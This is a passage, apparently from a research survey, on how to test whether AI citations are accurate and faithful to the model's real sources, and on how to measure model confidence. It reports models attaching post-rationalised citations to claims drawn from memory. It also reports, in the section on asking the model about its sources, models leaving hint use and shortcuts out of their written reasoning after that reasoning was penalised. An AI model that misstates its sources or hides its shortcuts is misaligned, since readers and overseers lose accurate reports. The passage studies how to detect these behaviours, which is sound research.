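People are too slow to check every citation in a large test, so researchers usually automate φ. One option is an entailment classifier, a model trained on pairs of texts labeled by whether the first implies the second. It takes the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The classifier in ALCE has 11 billion weights and outputs 1 if the premise implies the hypothesis, and 0 otherwise.

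The other common option is a judge model, a general language model with written instructions. *Dr.Credit* (2026) has its judge split the claim into factual parts and check each against the sources. The judge gives 2 points only if the sources support every important part and qualifier, and 1 point if they support at least one part but not all. If the claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, a source that supports only the 2024 launch gets 1 point. The instructions also forbid using outside knowledge. Without that rule, the judge might rely on the bridge's opening date from its training data and approve the page of dimensions as a source for "1932".

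To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare the labels with the verdicts. They often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. ALCE's classifier agreed with people at a kappa of 0.70 on recall and 0.53 on precision. When it called a citation irrelevant, people agreed only 66% of the time. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports better results for a judge model, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 on five kinds of judgement, each tested on 200 examples. In GANDR's legal test, two law-trained annotators found problems in 80% of the claims that the judge flagged, and the judge caught 88% of the claims with problems. The annotators were collaborators on the project, so they may have shared the research team's expectations.

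An AI judge can do well on average but miss the errors that matter most. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested fourteen model configurations on real legal citations, some of them altered. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to the wrong case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. They tended to accept a page because it discussed the right topic, even if it didn't support the specific claim. Newer models may do better. The real miss rate may be somewhat lower, since legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

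Catching more errors usually meant more false alarms. Suppose 50 citations out of 1,000 point to the wrong page. At the rates measured on court opinions, GPT-4o would catch about 30 of them but also flag about 330 of the 950 good citations, so a reviewer would have to check about 360 in total. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag only about 39 good citations, but it would catch about 18 of the bad ones and miss the other 32.

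Errors on individual claims sometimes cancel out in the totals. In a sample for LLMpedia, the judge gave each of three verdicts to 33 claims, and a human expert's totals were 37, 24 and 38. The two larger totals are close enough for a rough estimate, but this doesn't help a reader who needs to know about one particular claim.

A judge's overall scores also become less reliable when developers use the same judge to choose the answers. In ALCE, the classifier scored ChatGPT's citation recall at 75.3% on one set of questions, close to the 74.7% from human raters. When the researchers generated four answers per question and kept the one the classifier scored highest, recall rose to 83.9% by the classifier's scoring but only to 79.3% by the human raters'. Selection improved the citations, but it also favoured answers that the classifier scored too high.

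### Using a judge on new material

An automatic scorer that works on one set of answers may fail on another. Ding and colleagues tested eight scorers on five sets of AI-generated answers that people had already judged for support. They measured how often a scorer ranked a supported statement above an unsupported one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives their results for three of the scorers: an entailment classifier; MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents; and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words but wasn't trained to judge support.

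| Set of answers | Entailment classifier | MiniCheck | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (answers from search tools) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA (expert questions) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| HAGRID (long answers with short sources) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Of the eight scorers, the entailment classifier did best on AttributedQA but was close to chance on LFQA. LFQA's long sources may explain the failure. Its long answers alone don't, because the classifier also did best on HAGRID, which has long answers but much shorter sources. Ding and colleagues could not isolate the cause. MiniCheck was the most consistent scorer across the datasets, but no scorer did well on ExpertQA, where the highest score was 0.62.

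They also tried choosing, for each set, the scorer with the best average on the other sets. This did worse than always using the entailment classifier, even though that classifier failed on LFQA. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the first four sets, but it cost about 100 times as much, and 15% of its replies contained no usable score.

Agreement between judge models is weak evidence that they are right, because they can make the same errors in judging support. On 160 examples, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83, but with people at only about 0.47. Ding and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of the answers to be checked and choosing the judge that does best on it. This seems sound, but a small sample may not contain enough rare errors, such as citations to the wrong page.

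### Why yes or no is too coarse

Studies define partial support differently and vary in whether they count it as support. *InsightRAG* (2026) combines full and partial support into a single "Supported" rate. The judge's instructions in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), like those in *DEEPRUBRIC*, can count support for most of a statement as full support. They define partial support as support for more than half of a statement, but their example is a statement with two points, only one of which the passage supports. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) calls support partial when a claim has some basis in the source but goes beyond it, for example by generalising too far. A published support rate of 90% could therefore mean very different things depending on the rules used.

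Dropping a few words from a claim can take it beyond its source. Suppose a report states that 100 people started taking a painkiller, 40 completed the course, and 30 of those 40 reported less pain. The report fully supports the claim "75% of those who completed the course reported less pain", because 30/40 is 75%. If an AI's answer instead states that "75% of people who started the drug reported less pain", the denominator changes from 40 to 100. The report only partly supports this claim, because it shows less pain in only 30 of the 100 and gives no result for the 60 who didn't complete the course.

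Splitting the sentence can hide this error. If a program reduces it to "people took the drug" and "75% reported less pain", both pieces seem to match the source. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each piece had its own evidence and a reliable verdict, but could make results worse otherwise. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) therefore compares the evidence for each piece with the full claim, though this can still miss context elsewhere in the source.

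Claims with full support can also differ in how much the reader still has to check. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes labelling how a claim relates to its source. In one example, a company's report contains the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". An answer can quote the figure, round it or paraphrase the sentence. Giving the figure as "revenue" relies on the assumption that the user means total revenue. If the user asks whether the company is doing well, the answer depends on a judgement about what counts as doing well, which no single sentence in the report can settle.

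The table applies their categories to the bridge. The source about tolls is invented.

| Kind of support | What the source contains | Claim | What the reader still has to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation | "The bridge opened on 19 March 1932" | The bridge "opened on 19 March 1932" | Whether the surrounding text changes the meaning |
| Paraphrase | The same sentence | The opening took place on 19 March 1932 | Whether the new wording means the same |
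| Deduction | The opening date, and the end of construction in January 1932 | The finished bridge stayed closed for at least six weeks | Whether the reasoning is right |
| Deduction with an assumption | The opening date | Cars could cross the bridge from 19 March 1932 | Whether the bridge opened to cars that day |
| Induction | The toll rose in each of the past five years | The toll will probably rise next year | Whether the past is a good guide |

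These labels would help a reader decide where to spend time, because a deduction may depend on a fact that isn't in the source. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of three *Lord of the Rings* films that run 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The total of 558 minutes follows only if the reader knows that these three films make up the trilogy and all the times are for the cinema versions.

The proposal is still untested, so it is not yet known whether people or judge models can apply the labels consistently. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that almost any inference can be described as depending on an unstated assumption, and they leave open how to label a claim that draws on several passages, especially when those passages disagree.

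## Testing whether the stated grounds produced the claim

To find out whether the museum's page led a model to write "1932", a tester has to change what the model reads or examine its internal activity as it writes.

Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. The causal condition is the basing requirement applied to citations, and post-rationalised citations fail it.

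This definition has consequences that testers can check. If they alter the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement from a different document or from memory. If they add irrelevant text to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

### Planting a phrase in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding irrelevant text changes which document a model cites. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset with five retrieved passages in its context. They then took a phrase that the model had given a citation, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to another document. They asked the question again and recorded whether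 the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

The model cited 12% of the altered documents that the researchers had picked at random, 57% of those it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% of those it had cited for something else. These are shares of altered documents, so they don't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised, although the paper's abstract suggests this.

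The test assumes that a document which merely contains the words "Emperor penguin" is no evidence about which penguin is the largest. If the model cites it, the model probably generated the answer first and then cited a document with matching words. The test also assumes that the added phrase doesn't change which text the model attends to or bases its answer on. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that confirming this would require examining the model's internal states. A planted phrase may also give real support when combined with the surrounding text. A page about penguin sizes that ends with "Emperor penguin" is a better source than a random page with the same ending, which may explain part of the gap between 57% and 12%.

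*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and added a control by subtracting the rate at which the model would cite the document without the planted words. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

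When Khan and Bhuyan planted a claim's words in a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. A rate from one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model cites elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the results can be read another way, because the altered passage did contain the claim's words and a model that cited it may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages.

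The control matters most for documents that the answer already cites for something else. The model had cited every one of these documents before anyone altered them, so the control rate is 100%. Planting words in them lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%, but without the control, a scorer that counts any citation of the altered document could mistake those figures for evidence that the model followed the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan found an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points when they counted only citations attached to the planted claim. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the same phrase, so their 55% may not have this fault, but they ran no control.

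Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to make citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan ran the test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None did detectably better than the original model, and one, R-Search, did 3 points worse on the web-page questions. The test would probably have detected an improvement of about 7 points. But all the agents worked from fixed passages, so the training may still affect how they cite when they run their own searches.

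### Replacing a value in the passages

A more direct test changes the source so that it contradicts the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) take a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages, replace it with a false value throughout the passages, and ask the question again. Suppose they change 1932 to 1962 in every passage about the bridge. If the model now answers "1962", it took the year from the passages, and if it still answers "1932", it used its memory. They discard answers that contain neither value and exclude values that appear in the question, because the model could read them there.

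The test used six open models and 800 factual questions from the ASQA dataset, with five retrieved passages for each question. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those claims with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% |
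| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% |

The four models larger than 1.5B parameters cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory and 93% to 98% of those they took from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell the two apart by checking whether a claim has a citation. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037 and cited two of the passages, although the edited text gave the date as 1866.

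Within the Qwen family, larger models used memory more often. But Llama-3.1-8B did so more than Qwen2.5-14B, so size isn't the only cause.

The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one. The table uses changes of 18 to 40 years. With changes of 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. With changes of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Most users would want a model to reject an absurd date, so the small changes give the fairest estimate of how often a model ignores a believable source. Qwen2.5-7B's rate also rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

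The test can be wrong in either direction about the source of the original answer. A model may have originally taken the year from the page and fallen back on memory only because the edited year looked wrong. Wallat and colleagues' definition allows this, but the test counts the claim as coming from memory. A model may also have used its memory while the page agreed with it, and followed the page only once they disagreed. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages on 191 of them. Nobody knows which source it used for those 191 before the edit. The rates in the table are therefore not estimates of how many citations are post-rationalised in ordinary use.

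Some models also flag the edit. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave both values and questioned the source. In one example, the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, and the model repeated the date but warned that it might be an error. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as based on the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

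### An error that inflated the rates

The first version of the test roughly doubled most of the rates because Abbas and colleagues had replaced values in the text of each passage but not in its title. For example, if a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" is edited to give the year as 2029, a model can still read 2016 in the title, and the test would wrongly record that the model used its memory.

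The error showed up when people judged a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. They disagreed with the labels in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them because of this error. After Abbas and colleagues edited the titles and excluded values in the questions, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone who repeats the test should search the whole prompt for the old value, since a web address, caption or file name could also contain it.

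To check the corrected labels, three people later judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 83% of the answers. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the false passage, often while objecting to it. The judges tended to attribute these false answers to the model's memory.

The study has other limits. All the models are small by current standards. The trend within the Qwen family suggests that larger models might use memory more, but nobody has tested this with the same method. The method works only for claims with a number that also appears in the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers had such a number, but only 17% to 22% of the answers on two other sets did. Those two sets produced four and three claims from memory, too few for a useful estimate. Abbas and colleagues also discarded 19% to 24% of the records because the answer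 contained neither value, and these cases may differ from the rest.

### Detecting memory without editing the passages

Replacing a value requires generating a new answer for every claim, so a method that takes less computation would be useful. Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of scoring how likely a claim was to have come from memory. They evaluated each by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random claim from memory scores higher than a random claim from the passages, so 0.5 is chance.

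Entailment checking, which tests whether a passage implies a claim, averaged 0.51. Three other entailment classifiers did little better. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it wrote, so the claim will always pass a support check. This is true when the page agrees with the model's memory, because claims drawn from either one are then fully supported.

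It doesn't explain the result of this test, because the edit had removed the true value from the passages. With Qwen2.5-7B, the claimed value appeared in none of the 35 passages cited for claims from memory, but it appeared in the cited text for 96.5% of the cited claims drawn from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the claimed value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The classifiers were small models that missed a plain contradiction, so part of the result probably reflects their weakness. A better classifier might do well on this test and still not help in ordinary use, where the model's memory and the passage usually agree.

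The best signals compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the point where it writes the disputed value. If a model is already confident of "1932" without the passages, adding them changes its prediction very little. The best two of these signals had an average AUROC of 0.79. Averaging over the whole sentence lowered this to about 0.7 or slightly less, because most words in a sentence give no evidence of where the year came from.

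Even 0.79 is optimistic for a deployed system. Abbas and colleagues knew which value they had replaced, but a real detector would have to score every number in the answer. Doing so lowered AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B. The signal also measures whether the model can produce a claim from memory, not whether it did. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages, AUROC was only 0.65. A detector would be most useful for these claims, because they are the only ones that could have come from memory.

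### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose a system uses such a detector to flag claims that may have come from memory. A correct flag prevents a reader from being misled about the source, while a false flag makes the reader doubt a good citation. Let p be the precision, which is the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed claim cost c. The average gain from a flag is

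p × c − (1 − p) = p × (1 + c) − 1

This is above zero only if

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If both errors are equally bad, c is 1 and precision has to exceed 0.5. If a miss is three times as bad as a false flag, c is 3 and precision only has to exceed 0.25. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues measured was 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, the average net benefit per flag would be −0.1 at c = 1 (0.45 × 2 − 1) and 0.8 at c = 3 (0.45 × 4 − 1).

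Precision is low partly because most claims don't come from memory. Suppose a system makes 1,000 cited claims, 80 of them from memory. A detector correctly flags 40 of the 80 and wrongly flags 92 of the other 920 (10%), so its precision is 40/132, or about 0.30. At c = 1, the flags have a benefit of 40 and a harm of 92, so the system would do better without them. At c = 3, the benefit rises to 120, which outweighs the harm of 92.

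Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector isn't accurate enough to act on. That follows if a miss and a false flag are equally bad, but they also point out that a miss misstates where a claim came from, while a false flag only makes the reader check a sound citation. With a miss weighted three times as heavily as a false flag (c = 3), flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B, 7% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but not on the other three models. A developer therefore has to estimate c for the product and measure precision on that product's own answers before deciding whether to use the detector.

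### Removing parts of the context

Another way to look for a claim's source is to remove parts of the context and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a method that does this for each sentence. It removes random sets of sentences and calculates how probable the original answer is each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

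log odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the context and 0 if it isn't, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The odds are the probability of the answer divided by the probability of anything else. A weight of 3 means that removing the sentence divides the odds by e³, or about 20. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 trials were enough to score a context of 98 sentences.

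Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a model's statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. The two give different results when a model misreads its source. For example, if a model takes the opening year from a line about the end of construction, a search for supporting text may find nothing, while their method, ContextCite, should point to that line. ContextCite can also find a planted sentence that changed an answer.

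But the effect of removing a page doesn't show whether the model took the answer from it. If another page gives the same year, or the model remembers the year, the page gets a low score even if the model used it. Unlike removal, replacing the year on every page makes the pages conflict with the model's memory, so the model has to answer from one or the other.

Abbas and colleagues found that ContextCite had an AUROC of 0.51 for separating memory from context on Qwen2.5-7B. Simpler methods based on removing passages did somewhat better, but worse than the signal at the disputed value. ContextCite was built to measure how much each sentence contributes, and this result doesn't count against it for that use.

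### How models produce citations

Several studies from 2026 look for the parts of a model that produce citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) used activation patching to study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's preference for a citation's opening bracket over a full stop.

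When the question is "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the document is about Uganda's capital, an early part of the network marks "Uganda" in the document, and the mark then carries over to the same word in the question. Copying the activations at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Many components in later layers also contribute. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.

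The activations at the answer itself were not among the strongest influences on whether the model cited the document. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may produce the citation by matching names, in parallel with producing the answer. This fits the Joker case, where four planted words moved a citation. But they didn't trace how the model produces answers, so they haven't shown that the two processes are separate. Their irrelevant documents also seem to have been about other subjects, so matching names would have been enough to rule them out. The model might use more information if it had to choose between two documents about Uganda.

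Evidence from outputs also suggests that a model's citations and answers can change separately. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) reports a test in which a Qwen model answering legal questions was told it could leave out an article number if it was unsure. The share of answers with a citation fell from 96.4% to 57.3%, but accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. The missing citations may still have been faithful. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) describes two models that learned during training to put citation numbers in suitable places, although their claims didn't depend on the cited source.

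Using memory doesn't always make a citation worse. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) compared supported and unsupported citations in long reports by two Llama models. Supported citations came with stronger activity in the feed-forward layers, the part of the network that researchers associate with stored knowledge. Dassen and colleagues suggest that a model can use memory to confirm what it reads. Their detector had an AUROC of up to 0.74, but it predicts whether the source supports the claim, so it can't show whether the model relied on the source.

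Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's internal activity with and without a passage. Across nine models, this comparison distinguished passages from before and after a cut-off date with an average AUROC of 0.84. They used an earlier date as a sign that the passage had been in the training data. A model could have answered from memory if it was trained on the passage, but it may not have done so, and Yu and colleagues state that their method can't identify the source of an individual answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach, training classifiers on internal activity to predict whether an answer came from memory or from the context.

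### Asking the model where an answer came from

A user can also ask the model whether it used the document. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied what determines the model's reply to that question, in four models with 7 to 32 billion weights. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. The researchers let a model answer a simple question, changed some of these stored results, and then asked the model whether its answer came from the context or from its own knowledge.

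Removing or replacing the document at this stage never changed the reply. For example, a model read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then replaced the document with one about something else, and the model still attributed its answer to the context. The model could quote the new document, so it had access to the text but didn't use it to work out its reply.

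The researchers then took two runs in which a model gave the same answer to the same question but with different documents. They copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run into the other. The reply followed the copied results every time, although the words and the document stayed the same. So the reply depends on a trace of the earlier processing and isn't simply a plausible account made up from the visible text.

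This doesn't show that such replies are accurate, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the original reply was the one they expected, and they used a single wording of the question. The trace may also record that a supporting document was available, whether or not the model used it. A model that remembered "1932" and had the museum's page in its context might therefore attribute the answer to the page.

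Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may describe taking a date from a page. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models often used hints in a question without mentioning them in their written reasoning. Google reported in October 2026 that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts there, and it left a larger share of the shortcuts it took unmentioned. Written reasoning can help a tester choose which source to edit, but the tester still has to make the edit and check whether the answer changes.

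### Whether a reader who can check the source should care

A reader who wants one fact and will check it against a trustworthy source needs only a correct citation, even if the AI system did not use the cited source to produce the claim.

Khan and Bhuyan argue that post-rationalisation defeats a careful reader's check, because the reader finds the claim's wording in the cited passage and is reassured. But their own example suggests that checking whether the passage supports the claim would catch the error. Someone who finds "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a plot summary of a cartoon should see that the passage doesn't support a claim about a film.

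Faithfulness matters more when the sources disagree. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for an event, 1934, and a search returns four pages that give 1932 and one that gives 1934. If the model answers from its training and cites the page that agrees, a reader who checks the citation will find that it supports the answer and won't learn that the other four pages contradict it. A model that based its answer on all five pages would be more likely to give 1932.

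Replacing a value in the source passages also tests whether a system will follow an updated page, which is useful to know even if the test can't settle what caused the original answer. When dates were changed by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the old value for about 5% of claims and Qwen2.5-14B for about 9%. Rates could be quite different for prices or current models, but a company can run the test on its own system if it can edit the passages and ask again.

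Following the source can also produce an obviously false answer. In one example from Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B read an edited passage and answered that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation. When memory and the page conflict, the objections from Qwen2.5-14B are more useful to a reader because they give the page's answer and warn that it may be wrong.

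## Handling claims that rest on the model's memory

A model often has to answer without a retrieved source, because the product may have no search tool or the search may have found nothing useful. If the model then gives a date such as 1932, there is no source text to check or edit. The system can search again, decline to answer, or answer and state its confidence. People with access to the training data can also try to trace the claim to that data.

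A system should search when a source probably exists and the claim either matters or may have changed. It should look up the bridge's toll, for example, however confident the model is. It should abstain when the search fails and a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. If a wrong load limit for a lift does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty rule for guessing implies that the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. Stating a confidence level is useful when the reader can act on it, for example by checking the most doubtful claims first. Tracing is useful when a developer wants to know why a model keeps making the same mistake.

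Abstaining and stating a confidence both require a good estimate of the chance that the claim is true.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out true. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, states 90% confidence in each, and 70 of them are true. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the model makes another 100 claims at 50% confidence, and 70 of these are true as well. Over all 200 claims the average confidence is 70%, and 70% are true, so the average gap is zero even though every number was 20 points off. Researchers therefore usually group claims by stated confidence and average the sizes of the gaps:

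ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in group b − share of group b that is true|

Here n_b is the number of claims in group b and n is the total. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20 in this example, and 0 would be perfect.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be of little help. If it states 70% for each of 100 claims and 70 are true, its calibration error is zero, but a reader can't tell which 30 are false. The Brier score accounts for this. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better.

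| Confidence stated for 100 claims, 70 of them true | Calibration error | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% for all of them | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all of them | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 50 claims (45 true) and 50% for the other 50 (25 true) | 0 | 0.17 |

### Token probabilities

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model gave to "1932" as it wrote the answer. Recording this takes almost no extra computation. But it measures how likely the model was to write those characters, so it can understate the model's confidence in the year when the probability is divided between "1932" and "March 1932".

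A variant asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as a confidence score. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which this score tracked accuracy in sufficiently large models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that in small models, the spread of the token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the models' stated confidence. Both measures require access to token probabilities. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) notes that private models provide neither these nor internal states, which is why much research has turned to methods that need only the model's text.

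### Asking the model

The easiest of these methods is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. With four options, a model that guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a person with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

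The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so part of a good score may come from answering more questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had given 82.7% as its confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The best models weren't overconfident. Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question. One type was about facts meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models stated 25% confidence on these questions but were right far more often, perhaps because the wrong options were easier to rule out than intended.

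Small models do much worse. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured the confidence of five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, in three ways. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass. In the third method, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned 0. The three measures ranked the questions in very different orders, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. The rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.13 between number and label, 0.25 between label and decision, and −0.07 between number and decision.

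Under that scoring, a model should answer whenever it is more than 67% likely to be right. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they declined to answer 27% of those questions. Either the stated confidence or the decision to decline must have been a poor guide to what the model could answer.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Another method that needs only text is to ask the same question several times. Confidence is high if ten answers all give 1932 and low if they give six different years. A program first has to group answers that mean the same thing, so that "1932" and "in March 1932" count as agreeing.

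Ghosh and colleagues compared three methods on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right: agreement, stated confidence, and a reading of internal activations. Agreement had the worst calibration error, 0.068, against 0.033 for stated confidence. But it had the best Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, because it was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence looked well calibrated only because, after rescaling, it stayed close to the average accuracy. Choosing a method by calibration error alone would therefore have meant choosing stated confidence, the least useful of the three.

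Checking whether ten answers agree takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. The check also fails when the model has learned something false. A model trained on many copies of the travel page could answer 1934 all ten times.

### Reading internal activations

A probe is a small formula that estimates confidence from the numbers inside the network. In its simplest form it computes

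p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of weights that researchers fit on questions with known answers, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for each of two models that reason in writing before they answer. Each probe read the model's activations just after the reasoning ended. They fitted the probes only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, then tested them on TriviaQA and three other sets. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

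| Questions | Answers that were right | Calibration error of stated confidence | Calibration error of the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

On SimpleQA-Verified, the model's answers were almost always wrong, but its stated confidence averaged roughly 70%. The probe's estimates were far closer to the model's actual accuracy on every dataset, so the network contained better information about its chances of being right than its stated confidence reflected.

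The probe was much worse at choosing between answers to the same question. When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to a question, the probe ranked a right one above a wrong one only 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. It mostly detects which questions the model can answer, and some of that ability may come from the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, a simple program that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked, in nine of 11 combinations of model and question set.

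All these probes ran on small open models. Outsiders can't run them on the leading commercial ones.

### How a model recognises familiar names

*Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando, 2024) reports patterns of activity that show whether a model recognises a person or a film. Strengthening these patterns could make the model refuse to answer questions about people it recognised.

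Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Some of the model's internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can interpret) are active by default and lead it to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default, so the model answers. The model declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented name that doesn't activate those features. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model replied quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess.

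Anthropic also found that this can go wrong without any interference, when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The familiar name then suppresses the refusal, and the model makes up an answer. A model may likewise recognise the Sydney Harbour Bridge without having learned how many rivets it has. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and the study covers one model that is now old. But its experiments changed the features directly, which is better evidence of a cause than a probe's correlation.

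### Confident wording

Most answers don't include a numerical confidence level, so readers infer the confidence from wording such as "The bridge opened in March 1932" or "I think it was around 1932."

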